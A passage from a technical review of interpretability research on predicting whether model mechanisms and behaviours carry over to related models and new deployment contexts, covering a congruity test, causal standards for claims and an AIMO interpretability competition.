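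Li and colleagues measured attention only on familiar strings, so it didn't matter that some heads behaved differently on unfamiliar ones. But their method does require the link between heads and rules to hold across models. The link held less well for models trained with new settings, where the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

Huang and colleagues measured activations on the unfamiliar prompts themselves, so their method requires the link between activations and correctness to hold from one input to another. A variable that the model uses to produce its answer is more likely to stay informative about correctness than a feature that merely accompanies correct answers on familiar prompts, which can easily change with the currency symbol.

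A developer could use the first approach before deployment to decide which of several fine-tuned models to test most thoroughly, and the second after deployment to flag doubtful answers, but neither approach would work for both tasks.

### Carrying a mechanism over to a relative

A researcher who has found the country variable in one model may want to know whether a related model uses it too. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies of circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, examine a single model, so we usually don't know whether the same circuit exists in a model with a different seed or size.

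Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test of whether two models use the same algorithm that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. They then check whether a variant of model A has representations more similar to those of another variant of A than to those of a variant of model B. If both models use the same algorithm, this should happen only about half the time. The score, which they call congruity, is

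1 − | *s*/*n* − 1 |

where *n* is the number of rounds, each with one comparison starting from A and one from B, and *s* is the number of comparisons in which the variant was at least as close to its own sibling. With ten rounds, a result of 20 out of 20 gives a congruity of 0, and 11 out of 20 gives 0.9.

Sun and Toneva checked this on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

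They then tested real language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of all sizes use one circuit for this and GPT-2 models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, although two pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. The models within a family come from separate pretraining runs, so the result is further evidence that models can share a mechanism without sharing a base model.

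The test has two limits for studying deployment. A researcher must already know which components matter for the task, though they don't need an explicit algorithm. The result also depends on the choice of inputs, as it does with CKA, so two models could pass on 200 ordinary sentences and still use different mechanisms on unusual ones.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that even interventions, which are stronger evidence than probes, support only limited claims. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests, this shows that the activations affect refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new kinds of attack. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt requires even stronger evidence.

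By this standard, a researcher who wants to extend a finding about a mechanism to a fine-tuned relative of the model should repeat the intervention in that relative, on inputs from the new context. A shared base might reduce the work, because the same subspace *Q* might work in both models, as many probes do. Huang and colleagues came closest to trying this. Counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.892 on the country task in the base version of Llama-3-8B and 0.908 in the instruction-tuned version. This suggests that both versions compute the country in a similar way, but the comparison covers only familiar prompts and doesn't establish that one subspace would work in both.

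The standard is stricter than some purposes require. The claim that models with a certain head usually follow a certain rule is only about association, so evidence of association can support it if the next model resembles those already studied.

### A competition on robust reasoning

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that applies this kind of prediction to stronger models. It builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for models that solve olympiad-level problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, such as new numbers. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The organisers plan to use at least eight models, with 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test.

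The AIMO Interpretability Challenge has no results yet. Its website lists an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. The organisers have tried two simple methods on a sample of problems with one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the model's activations predicted robustness with 58.4% accuracy (±7.5), and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning reached 69.2% (±10.1), compared with 50% for guessing. These estimates are too imprecise to rank the methods, but they suggest that an ordinary probe is not enough to predict robustness well.

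### What is missing for deployed models

Predicting a model's general rule from its internals requires a set of related models whose behaviour in the new context is known. This is often feasible for fine-tuned models. A company with fifty support models fine-tuned from one base model could run forty of them with tools, record what they do, and look for internal differences that predict the behaviour of the other ten. It is mostly infeasible for separate pretraining runs, because hardly anyone pretrains a large model many times. Li and colleagues also expect individual attention heads to be less informative in larger models, and outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed models.

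The candidate rules are harder to obtain. Li and colleagues knew both rules because they had designed the task, and eighteen models still followed a third. For safety behaviour, a developer can only guess which rules a model might have learned. It might refuse requests that would cause harm, requests that contain alarming words, or harmful requests that arrive in a chat format. These rules predict the same behaviour on most safety training data, so the developer would have to write prompts on which they predict different behaviour, such as a harmless question about how to kill a Python process. These prompts would test only the rules the developer had thought of.

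Counterfactual simulation similarly requires knowing an algorithm for the task, though a partial one can help. For exam questions, Huang and colleagues knew only that the model works out the position of the right option before naming it, not how it solves the questions. The method did slightly worse than output probabilities on familiar questions (0.785 against 0.810) and slightly better when they added the misleading option. For open-ended work such as managing a customer's account, nobody has even a partial algorithm.

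Developers also need inputs from the new context, to find out how existing models behave there and to check the predictions. Deployment produces many such inputs, but only once the models are in use, and someone has to judge whether each response was acceptable. Before deployment, developers have to imagine the new context and may leave out the cue that changes the model's behaviour.

Simpler predictors, such as a prompt's distance from the training data or the agreement between models, don't require a list of rules. In the bracket study, the training settings alone predicted generalisation better than any internal measure when the settings were familiar. For fine-tuned models, the equivalent would be the base model and the fine-tuning data, so a study of the fifty support models should check whether their internals improve on predictions made from these alone.
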